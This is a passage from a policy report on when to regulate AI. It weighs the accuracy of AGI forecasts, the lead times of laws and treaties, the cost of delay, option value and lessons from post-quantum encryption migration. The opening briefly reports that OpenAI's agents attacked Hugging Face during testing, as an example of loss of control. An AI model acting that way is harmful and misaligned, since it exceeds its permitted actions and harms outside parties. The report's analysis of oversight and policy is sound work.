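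Loss of control may leave no such interval. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a power to block public release would not have stopped them. Anthropic's framework requires companies to report on riskier models they use internally, and it lists automated research as one of the four risks. But it does not make clear whether the agency could stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

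## Whether AI forecasts are reliable enough to legislate on

Even a trigger rule depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve, so almost everyone in this debate needs such forecasts to be roughly right. Most predicted dates for AGI are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. But forecasters have also put dates on many smaller steps, and by the end of 2026 enough of those dates had passed to suggest how large the errors are and where they come from.

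### What AI researchers expected

The longest record comes from surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares their forecasts of when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. Little more than a year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the 2023 survey moved that date 13 years earlier, to 2047.

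The researchers' forecasts were too late for some tasks and too early for others. In 2016 they gave AI even odds of writing a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do that by the end of 2022. They also gave it even odds of matching truck drivers by 2027, but pushed that date back in both later surveys. In 2023 they gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, even though their date for AI that could do everything had moved closer.

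The 2023 respondents were too cautious about some things. They expected at least ten years to pass before AI had an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. An AI-assisted proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, appeared in November 2026, three years after the survey.

Changing the wording of a question could move the forecast by more than it moved between surveys. In 2023, researchers asked for the year in which the chance of AI being able to do every task would reach 50% gave a date 17 years away. Those asked for the chance by particular years implied a date 34 years away. When the survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116 instead of 2047. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. A politician could honestly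 quote either date from the same survey. Changes between surveys that use the same wording are more informative. Even the later 2023 date, 34 years away, was sooner than the combined forecast from the year before.

### Forecasters with a stake

Those survey questions defined the milestone, whereas company leaders tend to name nearer dates and vaguer milestones. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025. When that date came, few people thought it was. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he didn't make clear whose code he meant. He later said this had come true inside Anthropic, but it wasn't yet true of the software industry.

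That same month Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tried to make this prediction testable and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. The post gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but said the prediction would have been better with intermediate steps that people could check along the way. With the deadline almost here, whether the prediction is right still depends on how "powerful AI" is defined, because AI can prove famous theorems but companies still need people for most kinds of office work.

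It is hard to say how far to discount an insider's forecast. Insiders and outsiders have both estimated how much AI speeds up programming, and AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, collected some of their estimates in August 2026. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff had put their own speed-up at about four times. A METR study had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thought that was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, settled on a factor of two.

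Financial interest probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In an earlier METR trial, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards they still believed the tools had saved them time, even though they had no stake in an AI company's share price.

People who warn about AI can have a stake too, in a cause or a reputation. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland used to favour later dates, partly because he thought people who already expected AI soon were more likely to be drawn to AI safety. Their group now campaigns for a pause, which is a reason to check its forecasts as carefully as a company's.

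### AI 2027 and its revisions

Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, the best-known dated scenario, in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who had already correctly predicted most of what would happen in AI between 2021 and 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author helped write the scenario. Some events came sooner than he expected. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, though he had predicted mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy that same year, though he had predicted 2025. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

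Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 when the AI Futures Project began drafting *AI 2027*, but it had changed by the time the group published. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The medians below come from its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row uses the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

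| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that the things it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's speed. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted, but its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The project had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and estimated the real lead at two months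 at most.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions have many choices about how to do it. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given an overall estimate of 75%. Coding progress was 4% faster than the forecasters' model actually implied, but only 66% as fast as shown in a graph they had published, which contained an error. In August they dropped some older predictions and raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. They said their biggest error was on public attention to AI, since the poll they had chosen showed no increase. They also conceded that China had not merged its AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in their scenario.

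By then the forecasters had three ways of estimating when AI could take over all of a company's coding, based on task time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue. Their confidence rose somewhat because all three gave similar dates. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

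Their main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even under their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. Careful forecasters will sometimes see a 4% event happen, but the agreement between the three methods had been weaker evidence than it looked, because the same few people had chosen the assumptions for all of them.

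The new forecast may prove just as fragile. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, its own contribution could be anywhere from a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 (1.3 and 3 raised to the power 0.8). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and had seen far more than other outsiders. Still, the most alarming forecast of the year depends heavily on data from a company with a stake in the outcome, and nobody else can check that data.

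### From test scores to effects

Forecasters have done better at predicting how AI will score on tests than at predicting how it will affect the world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience with AI, and half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

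| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at the year-end rate | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
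| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Forecasters underestimated AI revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern threefold. The median forecaster also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did raise it. These errors don't favour either side of the debate, because AI made more money and became more dangerous than forecasters expected but worried the public less.

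The survey provides little evidence about who is right about 2030, because those who expected AI to outperform people at everything by then did about as well as those who expected it later. People can agree on next year's test scores and disagree completely about what a system with those scores can do in an office or laboratory. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still need radiologists.

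Even within software, a system's apparent ability depends on the task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that task time horizons seemed to be about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tests. Its author had expected them to be about four times longer. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, horizons seemed to be two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, so the same model could have a horizon 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked tasks than on internal ones. Naam thought the gap between tests and internal work was much larger and growing, whereas the Redwood post found no rapid growth. Until someone settles that disagreement, a forecast based on test scores could be off by years even if the scores rise exactly as predicted.

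### What a false alarm costs

Jack Clark worried that officials who had heard a loud warning about AI would ignore the next one if nothing happened. Research on tornadoes somewhat supports this fear. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so residents of some areas hear many of them.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 that struck places with different shares of false warnings, holding other factors constant. Tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the share was one standard deviation higher. The result held when they measured false alarms over different areas and periods. Places with many false alarms may differ in ways they didn't control for, but some forecasters have drawn the same conclusion from experience. The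 Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes the Alabama meteorologist James Spann, who had "no doubt" that false alarms killed people in 2011. Almost 80% of the warnings in Birmingham had been false.

Surveys of residents are less worrying. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Respondents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their estimates were unrelated to the actual number of false alarms in their county. That number also did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Deaths are better evidence than self-reported behavior, so the effect is probably real. But an increase of 12–29% in deaths suggests that most people still heed warnings.

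Forecasters who issue fewer warnings miss more storms, and Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found in 2015 that people trust forecasters less after missed tornadoes as well as after false alarms. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of notice had effects of about the same size on casualties, so warning more readily would not necessarily save lives.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. People know within an hour whether a tornado warning was right, and taking shelter is easy. It may take years to learn that a warning about AGI was wrong, and a government that acts on it may give up a great deal. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who heard a failed AI warning became less willing to act on later ones. There are only individual cases, and they conflict. In February 2019 OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months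 later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have mocked the decision ever since, but that didn't stop the US government from blocking access to Anthropic's models in 2026. On the other hand, some officials used the disappointing release of GPT-5 to dismiss the prospect of AGI altogether.

People can also call a forecast a false alarm before its date arrives. When Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates back in the winter of 2025–26, The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The two forecasters complained that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing the single most likely year in their old forecast with the median of the new one. Kokotajlo and Lifland had contributed to the confusion by putting a year in the title and giving their medians much less prominence. A quiet 2027 would damage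 their credibility less if they had led with the probability that nothing dramatic would happen that year.

### What a legislator can still use

The probability that a defined system will exist within the next few years is more useful to a legislator than a median date. *AI 2027* gives a 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who use a similar though not identical milestone, put the chance at about 20% even by 2039, so their figure for 2028 must be much lower, perhaps a few per cent. Averaging such different numbers would produce a figure that hardly anyone believes. A legislature would do better to ask whether a particular rule would be worth having at the lower figure. If it would, the legislature can pass it without deciding which forecasters are right.

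Forecasters should also estimate the probability on the assumption that governments do nothing to slow AI down, as the AI Futures Project has explicitly done since August 2026. Otherwise, a forecaster who expects a strict law to pass may report a low chance of danger, and opponents could cite that number as a reason not to pass the law.

The range around any forecast date needs to be wide. After *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median moved two to three years later and then back, all within 20 months. The forecast from surveys of researchers moved by 13 years between one summer and the following autumn. Someone who offers a range of only a year or two for AGI claims much more precision than these forecasters have managed.

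Finally, a legislator can ask forecasters to say in advance what would change their minds. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions. Its author judged three to be on track, one clearly wrong (that open models would fade), two open and two too early to grade, and listed the evidence that would reverse each verdict. The AI Futures Project likewise named measures to watch during 2026:

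- **Task time horizons.** Progress at the scenario's speed meant that AI would complete three-week coding tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026.
- **The speed-up of AI research.** In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times faster by the same date.
- **Revenue.** The scenario's leading company earns $55 billion a year in 2026.

Two of METR's estimates now seem to conflict. Its longest time horizon for public models is 27 hours even at a 50% success rate, so progress looks slower than in the scenario, although METR's newer tasks are also harder. Its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic suggests that progress is faster than in the scenario. Anyone who chooses a measure after seeing the results can find support for either view.

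A legislature that wrote such measures into law would also have to plan for replacing them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests meant to challenge AI for years last only months, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. It would be safer for a statute to name a body that chooses and updates the tests than to name a test. A law that relied on a warning threshold would also have to specify what happens when a model may have crossed it but the evidence is uncertain. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

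## How to weigh acting early against waiting: lead times and a worked calculation

A forecast is of little use to a legislator who doesn't know how long a rule takes to make. This lead time runs from the decision to make a rule until it is in force and officials can enforce it. If a danger is five years away, a legislature with a lead time of one year can spend some time gathering evidence, while one with a lead time of six years is already late. Lead time is easier to estimate than the arrival of transformative AI because there are many past laws and treaties to measure.

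### How long rules take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations have taken effect in stages since, according to the law firm Cooley.

| Part of the AI Act | Start of the obligations | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
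| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside products such as medical devices | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed the last two dates. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the final text appeared on 24 July 2026. That was nine days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun. For the eight months between the proposal and the final text, companies were preparing for a deadline that might be postponed.

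Cobalt, another law firm, gives a practical reason for the delay. The technical standards, the procedures for assessing products and the Commission's own guidelines were still unfinished. Legislators had passed the law two years earlier, but companies did not yet have the detailed instructions they needed to follow it. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, had surveyed 29 European AI policy experts in mid-2024, just as the Act was becoming law. The experts broadly agreed that whether AI rules keep up with the technology would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on scope or technical detail. (Hardly any of them worked in industry.)

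Changing an existing law can be much faster. The omnibus went from proposal to law in eight months. It also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, that ban starts on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendments. A legislature that already has an AI law, a regulator and a list of prohibited practices can add to the list fairly quickly.

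American states have been faster still, at least with lighter rules. Scott Wiener introduced California's transparency law in January 2025, Governor Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect the following January. The process took one year, or nearly two counting from Wiener's first bill, which Newsom vetoed.

Treaties usually take longer. In 1980, negotiators in Geneva began work on what became the Chemical Weapons Convention. Countries could sign it from January 1993, it entered into force in April 1997, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. Some treaties are faster, such as the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Negotiations opened in December 1986, and it was in force by January 1989.

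The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision, have been among the slowest. Governments agreed in November 2013 to discuss them under a UN-backed convention on conventional weapons. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Even if they meet that date, it will have taken fifteen years to produce a text, and countries would still have to ratify it. The convention takes decisions by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement.

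"Diplomats are very slow," said Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, but activists mainly blamed Russia and the United States for resisting stronger language. A long lead time can therefore reflect opposition as much as procedure. Governments that now resist a rule could probably agree on it much faster if they came to want it. Executive branches can act faster than legislatures or diplomats when they already have the legal power, as the US government did with its export-control order in June 2026.

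### What a year's delay adds

A simple calculation shows how the lead time and the forecast together affect the choice between acting early and waiting. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real danger.

Suppose that a dangerous kind of AI has the same chance, h, of arriving in each year if it has not arrived already, and that a law takes L years to make and enforce. The chance that AI has still not arrived after L years is (1 − h)^L, so this is the chance that a law begun today comes in time. A law begun next year comes in time with a chance of (1 − h)^(L+1). The difference between the two is the risk that a year's delay adds:

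(1 − h)^L × h

This is the chance that transformative AI does not arrive for L years and then arrives in the following year, when only the earlier law would be in force. The timing of the law makes no difference if AI arrives sooner, when neither law would be in force, or later, when both would be.

The table applies the formula to a law that takes two years. The last column gives the same risk for a government order that takes three months.

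| Chance of arrival each year | AI arrives before a law begun now | AI arrives before a law begun next year | Risk added by the delay | AI arrives before a three-month order begun now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 2.8 points | 0.8% |
| 20% | 36.0% | 48.8% | 12.8 points | 5.4% |
| 33% | 55.1% | 69.9% | 14.8 points | 9.5% |
| 70% | 91.0% | 97.3% | 6.3 points | 26.0% |

Real forecasts cover most of this range. Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a chance of about 2% a year between now and 2050. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which comes to roughly 33–62% a year. Neither group was forecasting when a particular danger would arrive, so these comparisons are rough.

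As the forecast gets shorter, the risk added by a delay first rises and then falls. It peaks when h equals 1/(L + 1), which is one in three for a law that takes two years to take effect. Someone who raises their estimate from 33% a year to 70% therefore has less reason to hurry such a law, because it would probably come too late even if the legislature began immediately.

For slower laws, the peak is lower and comes at a lower yearly chance. If a law takes five years, a delay matters most when the yearly chance is one in six, and even then it adds only 6.7 points. At 70% a year, it adds just 0.2 points. Someone with that forecast who spends all their effort on a law like the AI Act is almost certainly wasting it.

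When h is high, a faster instrument matters far more than an earlier start. At 70% a year, starting now rather than next year on a law that takes two years lowers the chance of being too late by 6.3 points, while starting now on an order that takes three months, rather than on the law, lowers it by 65 points. At 3% a year, choosing the order over the law lowers the chance by only about 5 points, and a legislature might reasonably prefer the fuller debate of an ordinary law.

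But fast instruments usually depend on slow ones. An agency can issue an order within three months only if a legislature has already given it the power, and a trigger rule works quickly only because legislators have already agreed on it. People who think transformative AI is probably ten years away may therefore have a better chance of creating emergency powers than people who think it is one year away, even though they feel less need for them.

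The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The yearly chance stays the same.** Many people with short forecasts expect the probability to be concentrated in a few years, when AI might take over its own development. Delay would then matter most if the law was due to take effect during those years.
- **A law works completely if it comes first and not at all if it comes late.** If harm builds up gradually, a late law still prevents some of it, and the case for starting a slow law at 70% is stronger than the table suggests.
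- **The law does not change the arrival date.** This is roughly true of a disclosure rule but false of a pause.
- **The lead time is fixed.** A frightening incident could shorten it, and determined opposition could lengthen it.

The assumption about late laws probably matters most for policy. It is largely reasonable for someone who expects a sudden and permanent loss of control, but not for someone who worries about years of increasingly damaging cyberattacks.

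### The cost of a badly drafted rule

Starting early also makes a bad rule more likely. Let D be the harm that a rule would prevent if it were in force when AI arrived, and C the extra expected cost of starting now instead of next year. Starting now is worthwhile if

(1 − h)^L × h × D > C

For a two-year law at 20% a year, starting now is better if C is less than 12.8% of D, and waiting is better if C is more.

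Suppose D is 100, a badly drafted rule would cost 40, and another year of evidence would cut the chance of writing one from 50% to 25%. That 25-point drop makes C a quarter of 40, or 10. If a law takes two years to put in place, starting now is worthwhile when the annual chance of the danger arriving is 20% or 33%. At 3%, the danger is too remote to justify the added risk of a bad rule. At 70%, the danger would probably arrive before the law took effect, even if work started now. Starting now is better than waiting when the annual chance is between about 13% and 59%. If a bad rule cost only 20, that range would widen to between about 6% and 74%.

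The calculation so far assumes that a bad rule is expensive but still prevents the harm. A bad rule might also fail to prevent it, like Collingridge's imagined law against the dust from cars. In that case, starting now gives a 50% chance of a rule that works. Waiting raises the chance to 75% but gives AI an extra year to arrive before the rule takes effect. Starting now offers more protection only if 50% > 75% × (1 − h), which means h must be above one in three. The lead time doesn't change this comparison because it affects both choices equally.

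At 20% a year, this reverses the answer, and waiting is better. If the bad rule also does 40 units of harm, waiting is better at every value of h, because starting now never adds more than about 3 to the harm that the legislature can expect to prevent. A modest change in the assumed effect of a bad rule can therefore matter more than a large change in the forecast. People who agree on when AI will arrive can reach different conclusions about whether to act now just because they disagree about how much legislators would learn in a year.

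This reasoning doesn't justify waiting indefinitely, though. In the example, the first year of waiting raises the chance of a good rule by half, from 50% to 75%. A second year could raise it by at most a third, to 100%, and would probably raise it by much less.

The example also assumes that lawmakers settle the text on the day they start work, which they rarely do. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no duties for general-purpose models. Legislators wrote most of the Act's duties for these models after ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. They already had a bill, so they could use the new evidence without starting again. A legislature that begins now and leaves the uncertain details until late in the process can get much of the benefit of waiting without the delay.

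First drafts tend to persist. The Act's high-risk categories came largely from the 2021 proposal, and the EU had to postpone the duties attached to them. But a legislature can reduce this problem by putting detailed requirements in regulations or standards that an agency can revise. The need for evidence is a much better reason to delay settling the details of a rule than to delay starting work on it.

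### Which mistakes are harder to undo

Arrow and Fisher argued, in the case of wild land, that people who expect to learn more should be reluctant to do something they can't undo. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). He showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose irreversible actions too often, because the average leaves out the chance to respond to what they learn later. Economists call the benefit of keeping that chance "option value".

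Suppose that releasing a technology would bring a gain of 10 if it turned out to be safe and a loss of 8 if it turned out to be dangerous, with equal odds. The average result is a gain of 1, so a planner who looked only at averages would release it. Suppose also that a year of research would show whether the technology was safe, but that waiting would reduce the gain by a tenth. The planner could then release it only if it was safe, with an even chance of gaining 9, or 4.5 on average. Waiting is better by 3.5. It would have no such advantage if the planner learned nothing from the research.

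The same calculation can support waiting to regulate. Suppose a law that could not be repealed would bring a gain of 10 if the danger is real and a loss of 8 if it is not. A planner who expects to learn within a year whether the danger is real should wait to pass the law. Irreversibility favours caution about whichever action is harder to undo, but people on both sides of the AI debate think their opponents' preferred action is the harder one to undo.

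Most laws are easier to reverse than the release of a model's weights or a loss of control. The EU amended the AI Act less than two years after it took effect. Option value therefore generally supports disclosure and testing rules, which a legislature can repeal without much lasting damage.

It supports a pause less clearly, because a legislature can vote to end a pause but can't undo the deaths or the lost lead that the delay may have caused. Leaving a treaty may also be harder than repealing a domestic law, especially if withdrawal would make other countries suspect an attempt to race ahead.

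Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman built a more detailed economic model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In it, firms in many sectors choose when to replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. The new technology may permit disastrous misuse, but nobody knows at first whether it does. Each year without a disaster makes the danger seem less likely. If a disaster happens, it harms the sectors that use the new technology, and some of them can't switch back to the old one.

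Acemoglu and Lensman found that society should adopt such a technology slowly at first, then speed up as the evidence improves. They also found that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the possible damage grows in proportion to its productivity. A more powerful technology puts more at risk in every sector that adopts it early, so it is more valuable to learn about the danger first. Without regulation, firms adopt too fast because they do not pay for all the damage they might cause. Restricting every sector equally helps, but usually not enough, because sectors differ in how much harm they could do and how easily they could switch back.

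This result gives people who expect rapid progress a reason for restraint, but the model leaves out much of what they argue about. It covers firms adopting a technology, but not laboratories developing the next one or a rival country that might develop it first. It also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

Joshua Gans questioned that last assumption in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). If people discover harms mainly by using AI, slow adoption delays that discovery, so faster adoption can be better, especially if people can easily stop using the technology when something goes wrong. This fits Epic's sepsis tool, whose worst faults became clear only in hospitals, but not the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. Gans's argument therefore gives good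 reason not to hold back ordinary, replaceable products, but little reason to speed up work on systems that might do irreversible harm in the laboratory.

### Mosca's inequality and the deadline for replacing encryption

Governments have already had to weigh a long lead time against an uncertain arrival date in replacing the encryption that protects the internet. Much of that encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve but ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. Cryptographers have designed replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, that rely on different problems. Installing them takes years, and nobody knows when a large enough quantum computer will exist.

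Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test in 2013 for when to start. Mosca (2016), in *The quantum threat to cryptography*, set it out with three quantities:

- x is the number of years for which information has to stay secret;
- y is the number of years needed to replace the encryption;
- z is the number of years until someone can break the old encryption.

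If x + y is greater than z, it is time to worry. Suppose a hospital needs four years to replace its encryption (y) and has to keep each patient's records secret for 20 years (x). The last records it protects with the old method must stay secret until 24 years from now. If someone can break that method 15 years from now (z), anyone who has copied the records can read them while they should still be private. If y alone is greater than z, the old encryption fails before the replacement is ready, and Mosca warned that there would be "no quick fix".

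For an AI law, y corresponds to the lead time and z to the arrival of the danger. Nothing corresponds exactly to x, but a law that takes effect in 2029 can't withdraw a model that people downloaded in 2028, just as new encryption can't protect a file that someone has already copied.

In 2015 Mosca forecast z by giving a one-in-seven chance that someone would be able to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, by 2026, and an even chance by 2031. No quantum computer is publicly known to have done it, which is consistent with a one-in-seven forecast. He recommended working on y, the part of the problem that "we have some control over". He saw no reason to panic, because progress in quantum computing had been public and fairly gradual, but he thought avoiding a rush later would take a serious effort straight away.

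The US government originally planned to finish the change by 2035, a target that The Hacker News (2026) traced to a 2022 national security memorandum. The White House's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), set earlier deadlines for federal agencies' most important systems outside national security. Agencies must replace these systems' methods for setting up secret keys by the end of 2030, and their digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, by the end of 2031. The order doesn't give a reason for the extra year, but Mosca's inequality suggests one. A spy can record encrypted messages now and read them later, while a forger has to wait until they can break the signature method.

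That order was about quantum computers, but Mosca had defined z as the time until a quantum computer "or any other relevant advance" could break the encryption, and a relevant advance came in late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They did not name the affected methods, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the official post-quantum standards did not share the weaknesses.

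The National Security Agency had already responded on 2 December by urging operators of US national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the change. The agency said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). New equipment for these systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Buying the wrong equipment can also be an irreversible mistake. The agency warned that some devices bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

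In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster transition. Anthropic and OpenAI then said they would move their own systems by the first half of 2027, having previously planned to do so "several years out". This suggests that much of their y had been due to priorities rather than engineering. Hospitals and power companies have fewer specialists and more old equipment, so they probably can't shorten theirs nearly as much. The binding deadlines have moved less than the companies' plans. The NSA's advice does not change the June order, so civilian agencies covered by the order still have until 2030 and 2031.

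A faster change is possible only because the preparation started early. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first plan for post-quantum cryptography in 2016 and finished its first standards in 2024. If it had waited until a quantum computer was close, organisations would have had no approved replacement to install in December 2026. The standards proved useful against a threat that most of their designers had not been preparing for. This is a strong argument for starting early on the slowest work, even if the forecast that prompts it is wrong about the danger.

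NIST's early choice may still need correction. Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards, in work that it and OpenAI say is unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. Otto reported that Anthropic found no practical way to break either standard but became "somewhat less confident" in the long-run soundness of their mathematics. In 2016, Mosca had advised organisations to make switching easy and suggested using new methods together with old ones. An organisation that followed his advice can replace a failed standard without rebuilding everything that depends on it.

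## Whether shorter forecasts change public support for regulation

The most direct test gives little support to the idea that voters would demand more regulation if they knew how near powerful AI was. People who expect powerful AI soon often assume this, and it matters because governments can make rules faster when voters demand them. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told US adults that AI able to replace human workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and found that the date made no detectable difference to the policies people wanted.

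Polls still find that most people want AI regulated. The two results are compatible, because people may want regulation whatever date they expect. People who expect transformative AI soon may also want regulation more, even if a forecast would not change anyone else's mind. An ordinary poll shows only that support exists. Researchers have to ask the same people about their timelines and their support for regulation to learn whether the two are related, and they have to show a forecast to some people and not to others to learn whether it creates support.

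### How much support regulation already has

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States. Respondents read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, then chose one rule from each of several hypothetical pairs. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a rule that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The preference was clear in six countries, but in China it was too weak to distinguish from chance. People in all seven countries also tended to agree that AI requires regulation.

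American polls find large majorities for binding rules, though their size depends on the question. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute was founded to turn public concern about AI into regulation, and it recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join. Most of the policy questions offered two approaches.

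| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required government review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
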